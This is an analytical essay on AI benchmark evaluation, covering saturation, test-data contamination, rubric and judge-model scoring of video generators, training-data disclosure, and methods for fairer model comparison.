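A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. With *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> as the scores of the first and fifth models and *n* as the number of test items, their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

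The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied. If the first model scores 90% and the fifth 85% on 10,000 questions, the index is about 0.32. The index uses a standard error formula with √*n* in place of the usual *n*. Under the usual formula, the same five-point gap would be overwhelming evidence of a difference. The researchers deliberately reduced the influence of benchmark size because a few very large benchmarks would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

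Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data does not prevent it.

This conclusion rests on only four private benchmarks. If privacy cut the chance of saturation from a half to a quarter, the expected number of saturated benchmarks would fall only from two to one, and no statistical test could reliably detect that difference. So failing to find a benefit from privacy here is not good evidence that there is none.

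Even a firm result would not mean that private tests fail to prevent recall, because models can all reach 98% on a test they have never seen by learning to do the task. The holder of a private test should therefore expect to replace it eventually, even if nothing leaks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and regular updates. Larger tests were less saturated in their data, but this is partly built into the index, which gives the same gap between models more weight on a larger test.

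### What secrecy costs

Outsiders have to trust whoever holds a private test. Several Physics-IQ researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and the winner in 2025 was Google's VideoPoet. There is no sign that VideoPoet had any advantage, but readers could not check this. An independent holder would reduce the problem, although a closed model's maker would still receive the questions during the test.

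Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Rädsch and colleagues could correct Physics-IQ because its videos were public, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro covered the public tasks. TheoPhysEval's physicists found errors in their solutions only after Astra's answers differed from theirs. The holder of a private test could let independent reviewers check it, which would bring much of the benefit of publication with less risk of a leak.

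Every use of a private test exposes it a little. Even without web search, the TheoPhysEval runs sent the problems to the models' providers. Whether a provider may train on such requests depends on its terms.

A test can also lose its value without any question leaking if developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tries ten versions on 100 private questions and reports the best score. If every version has a true success rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the best will score about 86% on average. Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

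New material is expensive, so private tests are often small. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%, and Opus's score of 46 is compatible with a rate from about 81% to 98%. The three-problem difference could easily be chance, especially since each model had only one run.

Using unpublished sources to measure the effect of exposure is harder when the sources are videos. A laboratory could film LabInstruct's procedures at benches that appear in no public video, but this would also test whether generators can work with an unfamiliar workspace. If scores vary between videos with a standard deviation of 20 points, an evaluator would need about 1,600 public and 1,600 new videos for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain from exposure, and LabInstruct has only 81 videos.

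## Scoring with rubrics and paired instructions

New recordings are expensive, so evaluators also need ways to learn more from public clips. They can change how they score a generated video, or change the instructions they give the generator.

### Why likeness to the source clip is a poor score

The simplest way to grade a generated video is to compare it with the real recording, as Physics-IQ does. If the recording is public, this method gives the highest marks to a generator that replays it from memory. It also marks down a generator that does the task correctly but differently. In LabInstruct's scale task, the finger could press the "ZERO" button a second later than in the clip, or reach it from the other side, and the display would still change to 0.00 g. *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which rewards generators for matching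 real recordings, acknowledges that a different plausible continuation can receive a lower score.

Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) point out in *CRONOS* that the opening of a scene rarely determines exactly what happens next. For example, a single picture of a ball rolling on a table doesn't show its mass or speed. They therefore simulate each event three times with different physical settings and compare a generated video with the closest result. This is fairer than using a single simulation, but a correct outcome unlike all three would still lose marks, and a replay of any of the three would score well.

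A video's likeness to a reference is also an unreliable guide to whether it shows the correct event. *GeoFlip Preview* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 video generators on simulated scenes, such as an object near the edge of a table that either falls or stays put. LTX-Video-2B matched the reference videos most closely pixel by pixel but scored only 18.4% for showing the correct event. LingBot-World-Fast ranked tenth for pixel likeness but second for correctness, with 26.7%. Across all 16 generators, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.5.

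### How LabInstruct scores a video

LabInstruct uses a rubric instead. Of its 204 tasks, 163 come from Bilibili, 4 from YouTube and 37 from the two research collections. About half have one to three actions and the rest have four to ten. Each of the eight generators made one video per task.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote a checklist for each task from the instruction alone. Experts then checked the items against the instruction and the real clip, and revised or removed any that were redundant, impossible to judge by eye, or specific to one way of doing the task. This left 3,229 yes-or-no items, averaging 13.0 per shorter task and 18.6 per longer task.

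Most items belong to four groups, which cover whether the objects stay the same, whether the right actions happen in the right order, whether the expected changes appear, and whether everything moves plausibly. Each item has a weight *w* of 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is standard and 0.25 if it is supplementary. An item fails if the judge answers "no" or cannot tell from the video. For each group *d*, Fu and colleagues add up the weights of the failed items and convert the total into a score:

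$$V_d = \sum_{\text{failed items in } d} w_i, \qquad S_d = \frac{1}{1+V_d}$$

The core score is the geometric mean of the four group scores, and the overall score is

$$S = (S_1 S_2 S_3 S_4)^{1/4} \times C \times G_{\text{scene}} \times G_{\text{safety}}$$

The completion factor *C* is 1 if no critical item fails, 0.5 if one fails and 0 if two or more fail. The last two factors, for scene continuity and visible safety, are each 1 unless the judge answers "no" to any of that factor's items, in which case the factor is 0.

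In one of the longer tasks, an operator draws liquid into a pipette, picks up a small tube, flips it open and dispenses the liquid into it. Suppose that in a generated video the hand never opens the tube, which fails a critical action item. Two minor steps also happen in the wrong order, which fails a standard action item. The severity *V* for actions is 1.5, so the action score is 1/2.5 = 0.4. If the other three groups are perfect, the core score is 0.4<sup>1/4</sup> = 0.795. The critical failure halves it to 0.398. If the checklist also has a critical item requiring the tube to end up open, leaving it closed fails two critical items and the overall score is 0.

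Fu and colleagues adapted the 1/(1 + *V*) rule from *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where each further violation lowers the score by less than the one before. *VGI-Bench* also multiplies its score for following the rules by a score for completing the task, because an almost motionless video breaks few rules. LabInstruct's completion factor likewise gives a video in which nothing happens a score of 0 if the task has at least two critical actions, even though every object stays intact.

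### Scores from judge models and from people

The main judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which received four frames from each second of video. Four of the researchers also rated every video with the same checklists, without knowing which generator had made it. Pairs of raters agreed on an average of 80.7% of items, and experts settled the disagreements. Fu and colleagues then repeated the automatic scoring with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

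| Overall score (0–100) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | 44.4 | 60.1 | 37.3 |
| Wan 2.2 | 25.9 | 20.6 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 22.8 | 24.6 | 11.5 |
| LTX 2.3 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| LingBot Video | 19.5 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.4 | 17.5 | 5.8 |

MiniMax H3 had the best score from both GPT and people. Both judge models gave every generator a higher score than people did. GPT's scores were close to people's for the two leading generators but much higher for the weak ones, especially LTX 2.3. Gemini also scored Wan 3.0, a strong generator, almost 23 points higher than people did and ranked it first.

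GPT gave LTX 2.3 a score of 83.0 for keeping objects the same throughout the longer tasks, while people gave it 40.9. GPT evidently overlooked many objects that changed shape, merged or disappeared. The checklists usually treat a failure as critical if it makes a required object unrecognisable, so overlooking one or two of these failures can turn a score of 0 into a respectable one.

When the researchers doubled the rate to eight frames per second, the average score GPT gave rose from 30.7 to 35.2, even further above people's average, so its leniency was not a result of seeing too few frames. With more frames, it could presumably confirm more of the required actions. Wan 3.0 also moved ahead of MiniMax H3, by 48.9 to 48.6.

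The order of the top three also depends on luck. On 40 tasks, the researchers made two more videos with each of the three leading generators and kept the best of the three. This reversed their order: MiniMax H3's score rose from 55.3 to 57.8, Wan 3.0's from 53.7 to 64.8, and Seedance 2.0's from 52.8 to 66.8. Both judges and people rank these three above the other five generators, so their lead is much better established than their order.

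Judge models are often lenient with poor output elsewhere too. In *WMEval* (2026), which tests generators of interactive scenes, a judge gave 0.732 to the generator that people rated lowest, at 0.505. Their scores for the simulated reference videos were almost the same, 0.917 and 0.904. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that a judge of generated images deducted too little for visible flaws such as unreadable text. But in *InteracVid* (2026), the judge was harsher than people on the worst videos, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction. They need people to rate at least a sample of the videos from each generator.

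Comparing two judge models shows which questions are hard to judge, but it doesn't replace this check, because both judges can be lenient. Li and colleagues had GPT and Claude Opus rate the same videos. The two judges' scores differed by an average of 2.5 points for showing the correct event and 15.1 points for keeping objects intact. They still ranked the generators in nearly the same order on both questions, so a judge model's rankings are usually safer to rely on than its scores.

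### What the scores show if a generator has seen the clips

A checklist solves only half of the problem with likeness scores. A generator that does the task in its own way no longer loses marks for differing from the clip. But a replayed clip would still pass, because the experts had checked the items against that clip, and the score would not show that it was a replay.

Even a perfect replay would probably score below 100, because judges make mistakes. Li and colleagues found that Opus identified the correct event in 94.2% of their reference videos. Suppose a LabInstruct task has eight critical items and a judge scores each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The judge would find no critical failure in 66% of perfect videos and exactly one in 28%, so the completion factor would average about 0.80. Fu and colleagues do not report how the real clips score on their own checklists.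 Scoring all 204 clips would take little effort and would show roughly what a perfect replay could earn.

The low scores limit how often the generators can have replayed the clips successfully. LabInstruct's instructions describe what happens in the clip, so remembering the clip should help a generator. If every replay earned full marks, the share of tasks with a replay could not exceed the score. Based on people's ratings, MiniMax H3 could then have replayed the clips for at most 90 of the 204 tasks, and LTX 2.3 for at most 6. If the real clips earned only 80 on average, these limits would rise to 113 and 7. In either case, the true numbers could be zero.

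The scores also support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that none of these generators is reliable enough to be the only source of laboratory instruction. Exposure could only have raised the scores, and a lenient judge could have raised them too, yet the highest score people gave was 44.3. Most of the loss comes from missing critical steps, not from the scoring formula. When the researchers made the formula more forgiving of failures on long checklists, no score rose by more than 3.1 points. Without the completion factor and the two checks on scene and safety, GPT's scores for the three leading generators would be around 80.

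Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. GPT gave MiniMax H3 55.4 on physics tasks and only 18.0 on biology tasks, many of which come from a research collection called FineBio rather than Bilibili. We would expect such a gap if the generator had memorized Bilibili videos. But the gap could also arise because biology tasks often involve pipetting, and no generator scored above 35.7 on liquid-handling tasks. Separating the two explanations would require comparing tasks of the same kind from different sources.

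### Two instructions for one starting frame

To tell whether a model is replaying a source clip or can do the task itself, an evaluator can ask for something the clip doesn't show. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this, although its aim was to test whether generators respond properly to a change in the instruction. Its starting frames come from two public collections, nuScenes (driving) and DROID (robot arms), and show the moment just before an action begins. Each of its 319 tests has two instructions that differ in one physical detail. In one test, a grey van is driving alongside the car that carries the camera. The car accelerates hard under one instruction and brakes hard under the other, and neither instruction specifies which vehicle ends up ahead.

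The real recording has only one continuation, so replaying it could satisfy at most one of the two instructions. If both videos are correct, at least one is not a replay.

Cai and colleagues scored the videos singly and in pairs, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For a single video, it checked whether the video followed the instruction, obeyed basic physics and kept the scene stable. For a pair, it checked that

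- the two actions differed in the way the instructions did;
- the videos matched until the action began and then diverged plausibly;
- the backgrounds were nearly identical;
- the final states differed in the right direction.

The judge agreed with people on 82.3% of decisions, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%). The table gives results for five of the nine generators.

| Pass rate (%) | All checks, single | All checks, paired | Physics, single | Physics, paired |
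|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 70.5 | 42.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 69.7 | 40.1 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 74.0 | 28.8 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 64.4 | 12.2 |

Seedance 2.0 had the best average on single videos but came third on pairs. The paired averages overstate how many pairs were fully correct, because a pair can earn credit for matching backgrounds even if the action is wrong. Grok Imagine averaged 51.7% on pairs but passed the paired physics check on only 42.6% of them, so at most 42.6% can have been correct in every respect.

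Single-video scores therefore overstate how well generators respond to instructions, but part of the drop occurs simply because both videos in a pair must be good. If Grok Imagine passes the physics check on 70.5% of single videos and its failures are independent, both videos in a pair will pass about 50% of the time, not far above the 42.6% it achieved. The same calculation gives 41% for HunyuanVideo 1.5, far above its actual 12.2%, so it must often have made two plausible videos that did not differ as they should.

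We can measure the hidden failures more directly by counting how often a pair fails when each video passes on its own. The nine generators made 2,871 pairs in total, and in 314 of them both videos passed every single-video check. Of those 314 pairs, 13.1% failed the paired physics check, and 8.3% had final states that did not differ correctly. Checking one video at a time would have missed these failures, but they are much rarer than the gap between the averages suggests.

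A generator can fail a pair without replaying the source, for example if it has learned only one typical way for a car to brake. Li and colleagues' benchmark shows that this happens even when there is no source clip to memorize. It keeps the instruction fixed and changes the starting frame, and all of its 482 pairs of scenes are new simulations. In one pair, an object should stay put when it sticks out 0.39 m over an edge and fall when it sticks out 0.79 m. Wan 2.2 made it fall both times. MiniMax H3 kept a chair upright both when its legs were wide apart and when they were too close together to support it.

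Generators also fail when the important detail is hard to see. Cai and colleagues report that the final states differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that changed the force or extent of an action, but in only 14.2% of those that changed how slippery a surface was and 7.4% of those that changed an object's mass. A light cup and a heavy one look the same in the starting frame, so the generator has to work out the difference from the text. Success on a pair is therefore stronger evidence against replay than failure is for it.

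LabInstruct's checklists would make this kind of test fairly easy to add, because the researchers write them from the instruction alone. Scoring by likeness to a recording would require filming the new outcome. In one task, an operator clamps a square frame together with four binder clips, one on each side. A second instruction could start from the same picture but ask for clips on only two opposite sides, with a new checklist to match. A generator that relied on memory of the original recording would do better on the original instruction than on the altered one.

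A gap could also arise because the altered task is harder or less natural. To account for this, the evaluator would again need to test a generator that had not trained on the clips. Even then, the test would detect only large effects. If the difference between the two scores varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 45 points, 204 tasks give a standard error of about 3.2 points. The evaluator would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about nine points. In practice the difference would have to be larger, because many tasks come from the same video.

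### Instructions written without a source clip

Benchmark makers can also avoid source clips altogether. For *Sci-VBench*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 61 people with training in the relevant subjects, mostly graduate students, to write 1,253 instructions for scientific videos. The writers chose concepts from textbooks or courses and described only the starting conditions and what someone does to them. The instructions leave out the result, so the generator has to produce the correct one without being given it. LabInstruct's instructions do state the result, including the reading on the scale.

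There is no recording to compare with, so the scores depend entirely on the rubric. The writer of each instruction also wrote a short guide to what should happen and described what would earn each mark from 1 to 5. Visual quality, following the stated conditions, scientific correctness and consistency over time are marked separately. A second expert reviewed each set.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the written rubrics help. Without them, non-experts' marks for scientific correctness correlated at 0.68 with experts' marks. A different group of non-experts who had the rubrics reached 0.83. The best judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 0.72 with the rubrics, so it was a less reliable substitute for an expert than those non-experts were. The marks also did not depend much on who wrote the rubric. For 200 of the instructions, a second person independently wrote a rubric, and marks for scientific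 correctness under the two versions had a weighted kappa of 0.75.

The researchers tested 16 generators on a subset of 150 instructions. Experts gave the best one, Gemini Omni Flash, 3.06 out of 5 for scientific correctness. MiniMax H3, the best open-weight generator, received 1.54, although its visual quality was almost as good (3.64 against 3.76). The judge model again gave higher marks than the experts, this time to all 16 generators for scientific correctness. Unlike GPT on LabInstruct, it tended to exceed the experts' marks by more when the generator was stronger. This is partly because the lowest mark is 1, and experts gave several weak generators little more than that.

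More explicit instructions reduced the difference. When a language model rewrote the instructions in more concrete visual terms, the judge's score for HunyuanVideo 1.5's scientific correctness rose from 1.45 to 2.20. The rewritten instructions probably supplied some of the science that the generator lacked. LabInstruct's detailed instructions do the same by design, so a generator could score well on LabInstruct and badly on Sci-VBench without having seen any of LabInstruct's clips.

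Without source clips, no particular recording is the right answer, but a generator can still rely on recall. Textbook concepts are popular subjects for educational videos, and Sci-VBench gives the generator no starting frame, so it could pass by replaying any training video of the right phenomenon, whatever laboratory the video showed. On LabInstruct, a replay helps only if it continues from the bench in the starting frame. Gemini Omni Flash's lead over MiniMax H3 on Sci-VBench could reflect a better grasp of the science, more remembered science videos, or both.

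## Fair comparison between models with different or undisclosed training data

Gemini Omni Flash's lead on Sci-VBench is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how its training videos differed from MiniMax H3's. Such differences can put models in the wrong order even when every score is accurate. Suppose 30% of a test's questions are about films that model A has read detailed discussions of, and it answers all of them correctly. It gets 60% of the other questions right, so it scores 72% overall. Model B has read none of this material and scores 70%. Repeating the test would confirm both scores, but on a film that neither model has read about, model B would score ten points higher.

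Real models can differ by much more than this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares four open-weight base models, which have had pretraining but no later training. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after answering. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval this way and MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, ERNIE reproduced 85.4% and the other three reproduced none.

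Exposure can also differ between versions of one model. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, a model has to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for this task, its list included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. A judge model found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks that Kimi-K3.1-Pro attempted normally, and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. Some of the newer model's improvement on this benchmark may therefore come from exposure.

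A closed model's lead over open-weight ones is not by itself evidence of exposure. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) reports that on a search task, Google's Gemini embedding model had the right result among its first ten more often than its rivals, by over 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper takes this as a strong sign that the model had trained on closely related data, but a lead that large could also mean that the model is better at the task.

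The direct evidence of exposure also doesn't come mainly from closed models. The four base models above are all open-weight, as was the DeepSeek model whose LiveCodeBench score fell sharply on newer problems. An open-weight generator also leads LabInstruct. To attribute a gap to exposure, an evaluator needs more specific evidence, such as recited answers or a drop on new items that comparable models don't show.

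### Asking developers what they trained on

The most direct remedy is for developers to disclose their training data. In *MVEB*, El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues (2026) tested 33 video embedding models, which turn a clip into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar clips or match the clip to a text or sound. They compared each model's declared training data with the datasets behind the benchmark's 23 tasks. Eleven models had no declared overlap and 15 had some. The developers of the other seven had not named their training datasets, so the researchers marked these models "NA" instead of assuming that they had no overlap.

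For the rest, they report a percentage that Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, had defined for a benchmark of text embeddings:

$$z = 1 - \frac{\text{benchmark datasets the model trained on}}{\text{all benchmark datasets}}$$

The training data of the model eBind-full overlaps with 4 of the 23 tasks, so its *z* is 83%. This measure is rough because it does not distinguish training on the test clips from training only on the separate training clips in the same collection.

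A *z* of 100% can also cover only part of a model's training. The second-ranked model, e5-omni-7B, has a *z* of 100%, but its developers built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which is marked NA. The 100% can therefore describe only the data added in the later training, and what Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was trained on is still unknown.

Even so, disclosure lets readers separate a model's results on collections it trained on from its other results. MVEB's larger pool of tasks includes nine datasets for finding the video that belongs to a sound. eBind trained on three of these collections (AudioCaps, VALOR and VGGSound), while LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B, the benchmark's top model, declared no overlap. The table averages the published scores, which are higher when the right video ranks closer to the top of the search results.

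| Matching a sound to its video (0–100) | Three datasets eBind trained on | Six other datasets | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBind-full | 64.6 | 31.4 | 42.4 |
| LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B | 33.1 | 50.4 | 44.7 |

eBind is far ahead on the three collections it trained on and far behind on the other six datasets, but the models look about equally good when all nine are averaged. Training on the same collections may explain this, but the datasets also differ in content, and eBind may be better at the kinds of sound in those three. The overlap list covers only the 23 main tasks, so eBind may have trained on some of the other six datasets as well. Someone choosing a model for new footage would still learn more from the separate results for the two groups than from the overall average.

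Researchers can also pool their own evidence about contamination. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected 566 entries on 91 datasets, covering 42 models and training collections. It includes checks that found no contamination, which matter for a fair comparison because listing only the contaminated cases would make the most closely studied models look worst.

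### Whether disclosure costs more than silence

A leaderboard can easily put developers who disclose their training data at a disadvantage. The text benchmark's leaderboard at first showed only models with a *z* of 100% and models with unknown training data. This hid any model whose developer admitted to training on one of the benchmark's datasets, while models whose developers revealed nothing stayed listed. Users objected that this penalised transparency, and Chung and colleagues replaced the filter with a more detailed display.

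The "NA" label is fairer, but it doesn't affect a model's rank. On MVEB's ranking for models that handle text and video without sound, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B and its 2B version, both marked NA, take the top two places. They average 60.9 and 58.1, against 56.8 for LCO-Embedding-Omni-7B. But on the main ranking, the four models marked NA take the bottom four of 16 places, so models with undisclosed data don't always score high.

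Two cases from July 2026 show what developers can lose by being open about their training data. On July 8, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring the coding startup Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own test. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear and left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the test.

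Keeping material private evidently protects a test only from other companies' models. Even with access to the training data, Cursor could not state how much the code had helped, because measuring that would require a comparison model trained without the code. A Cursor product page lists CursorBench among Grok 4.5's results, possibly using a later version of the test. For Grok 4.7, Cursor reports 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1.

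In the other case, outsiders found the mistake. A German consortium released Soofi S, a German and English language model, along with nearly all of its training data. The data included rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, meant to familiarise the model with test formats. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), people who examined the data found rephrased questions from the actual test of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPQA has no separate practice questions, and its test is stored online under the default label "train", which the consortium's program had used to select data.

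The developers had noticed nothing during training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while its HumanEval score rose more, by 18.3 points, in the same stage. The practice questions together made up only about 0.05% of that stage's data. A company that looks for sudden jumps in its scores would miss this kind of exposure. The first version of the results had credited the consortium's choice of data with a 9.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Exposure might explain all or very little of that gain, because the two models' training data differed in many other ways.

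The consortium removed GPQA from the comparison for all models and recalculated the averages, which did not change the ranking. Nicolas Flores Herr, a project participant, argues that the episode shows that openness works, since outsiders could find the error only because the data were public. This is a good argument, though The Decoder mentions a further check on withheld questions that came from a consortium partner, not an independent group.

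The consortium now also searches its training data for word sequences that match test questions. This would catch exact copies but could easily miss rephrased questions like the ones that had leaked. Its other change, a list of approved data for each benchmark, deals with the cause more directly.

Both developers gave up a favourable result. A company that made the same mistake with closed data could have published the higher score without disclosing the mistake, and outsiders probably couldn't have proved it. Two cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they make it unwise to treat a model with a published flaw as less trustworthy than one whose data outsiders can't inspect.

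### What disclosure laws would reveal

Legal requirements reduce this disadvantage because all the companies they cover must comply. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template that asks for the names of large public datasets. For material the provider scraped itself, the template asks for the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies.

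An evaluator could learn from a fully completed summary that a company had scraped YouTube or Bilibili, but not which videos it took. The name of a public dataset would be more useful, because the evaluator could search that dataset for a particular clip. Published summaries can be less informative. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, for example, described sectors but gave no domain names.

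California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and whether the data include copyrighted, purchased or licensed material. It does not have to list individual works.

Neither law would therefore reveal whether a generator had trained on one of LabInstruct's 81 videos. The collection dates that California requires could still help with comparisons by date, because a clip uploaded after collection ended is unlikely to be in the training data.

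### Why companies stay silent

Companies have reasons not to publish more about their training data. The choice and proportions of data affect how good a model is, and a detailed list would help competitors copy the model. The AI Act's recitals call for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. Licences can also prevent publication. Even the Soofi consortium could not release a commercial archive of German newspapers and trade magazines, which supplied 1.3% of the data in its model's first training stage.

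Companies may also withhold details of their training data because of legal risk. In the lawsuit over Nova Reel, Amazon's defence is that the creators suing it have not linked the model to particular datasets, and a published list of videos could supply that link. A company in this position may sensibly stay silent whether or not its benchmark scores are inflated, so silence alone is weak evidence of contamination.

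A company can check for contamination itself and publish only the results. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's scores on exam questions it had found in the training data with scores on questions it had not found there. The differences were generally small and went in both directions about equally often, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results. It also removed HellaSwag's validation questions from the training data. GPT-4 scored 95.6% on those questions and about the same on a private set, as expected if the removal had worked.

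OpenAI's check is much better than none, and only OpenAI could have done it. But questions that appear online may be harder or easier than the rest, which could hide an effect on one exam or make one appear on another. The comparison is also weak evidence about any item if the search missed a paraphrase of it. Outsiders can't repeat the search, so they have to rely on OpenAI for both the method and the result.

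Companies might more easily accept a narrower disclosure, in which benchmark developers send a list of source clips and ask only how many were in the training data. The count would give the evaluator the upper limit on *e* that the earlier bound needs, at least for exact copies of the clips. It would still create some legal risk, because it would confirm that the company had used some of the material.

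### Giving every model the same preparation

Training data can make a comparison unfair even when no model has seen the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a legitimate practice called training on the test task, in which a developer includes material that resembles a benchmark's tasks, such as thousands of multiple-choice science questions, but not the test itself. A model with less of this training may score lower than another model even if it would score higher after the same preparation.

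One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same practice material before testing it. When researchers did this, much of the apparent advantage of newer models disappeared. On MMLU, older and newer models followed the same relation between scale and accuracy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who works at the institute, believes AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

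Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the method on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned 61 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, all with at least 1,000 training examples. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and they compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, the model rankings from two benchmarks had an average Kendall's τ of 0.52, meaning they put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had one of the largest increases, with its average τ with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

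This is good evidence that unequal practice had distorted the original rankings, though the researchers had dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example where it left more than a fifth of the models no better. The new rankings show which model would be best after further training, so someone who wants to use a model without further training still needs the ordinary score.

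Equal preparation also leaves memorised test items in place. As a simple approximation, let a model's score be the sum of its ability *a*, the benefit *f* of familiarity with the task, and the benefit *m* of having memorised test items. If fine-tuning brings two models to the same *f*, the difference between their scores becomes

$$s_1 - s_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + (m_1 - m_2)$$

The second difference is the one that worries evaluators who use public sources. Training Hy3 on other questions will not give it the HumanEval solutions that ERNIE can reproduce from memory. Familiarity and memorisation are also hard to separate in practice, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's training data contained many texts that work much like benchmark items.

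The method is usually impossible with closed models because outsiders can't train them. Some companies sell fine-tuning for certain models, but an evaluator could not confirm that two companies had trained their models in the same way. A benchmark such as LabInstruct also has too few tasks to set aside a thousand for training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a large training set. It fine-tunes each model on one randomly chosen example, then applies reinforcement learning to the remaining questions before testing the model on them. Rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became more consistent, but the method still requires changing the model's weights.

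If companies cooperated, equal preparation could also improve their incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses leaderboards as a game between developers who can tune their models for a test. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a state in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone), so some developer always has a reason to tune further. If the evaluator tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality. This is a mathematical result about idealised developers, and the evaluator would still need access to the models.

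### Ranges and tiers instead of exact ranks

When evaluators can't prepare models equally, they can publish a range of scores for each model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides the numbers for such a range for its four base models by recalculating every score with all detected leaked items marked wrong. It calls the recalculated score an Anti-Hack score.

| Average over 20 benchmarks | Ordinary score | Detected leaks marked wrong |
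|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The second column isn't a reliable ranking, though, because its scores are correct only if ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked items without having seen them. On HumanEval, its score drops from 100% to 3.7%, even though it solved all six problems that it had not recited. By the same calculation, it correctly answered about 97% of the unrecited questions in OpenBookQA and about 87% of those in GSM8K. But ERNIE may also have trained on the unrecited items, so these figures don't establish its ability either.

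The two columns are better read as the ends of each model's range. If one model's range lies entirely above another's, the first model is ahead even in the worst case. Of the six pairs, only Hy3 and DeepSeek meet this condition, with Hy3's range just above DeepSeek's. Even this result depends on the search having found nearly all of Hy3's leaked items, because Hy3's margin over DeepSeek's ordinary score is only 0.6 points. ERNIE's range contains all the others, so it could rank anywhere from first to last.

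Models whose ranges overlap can share a tier. MVEB already allows ties, for a different reason. It ranks models by a Borda count, in which each task awards points according to the order of the models, and two versions of eBind share third place. A tier based on possible exposure would be wider, and it would not imply a more certain order than the evidence supports.

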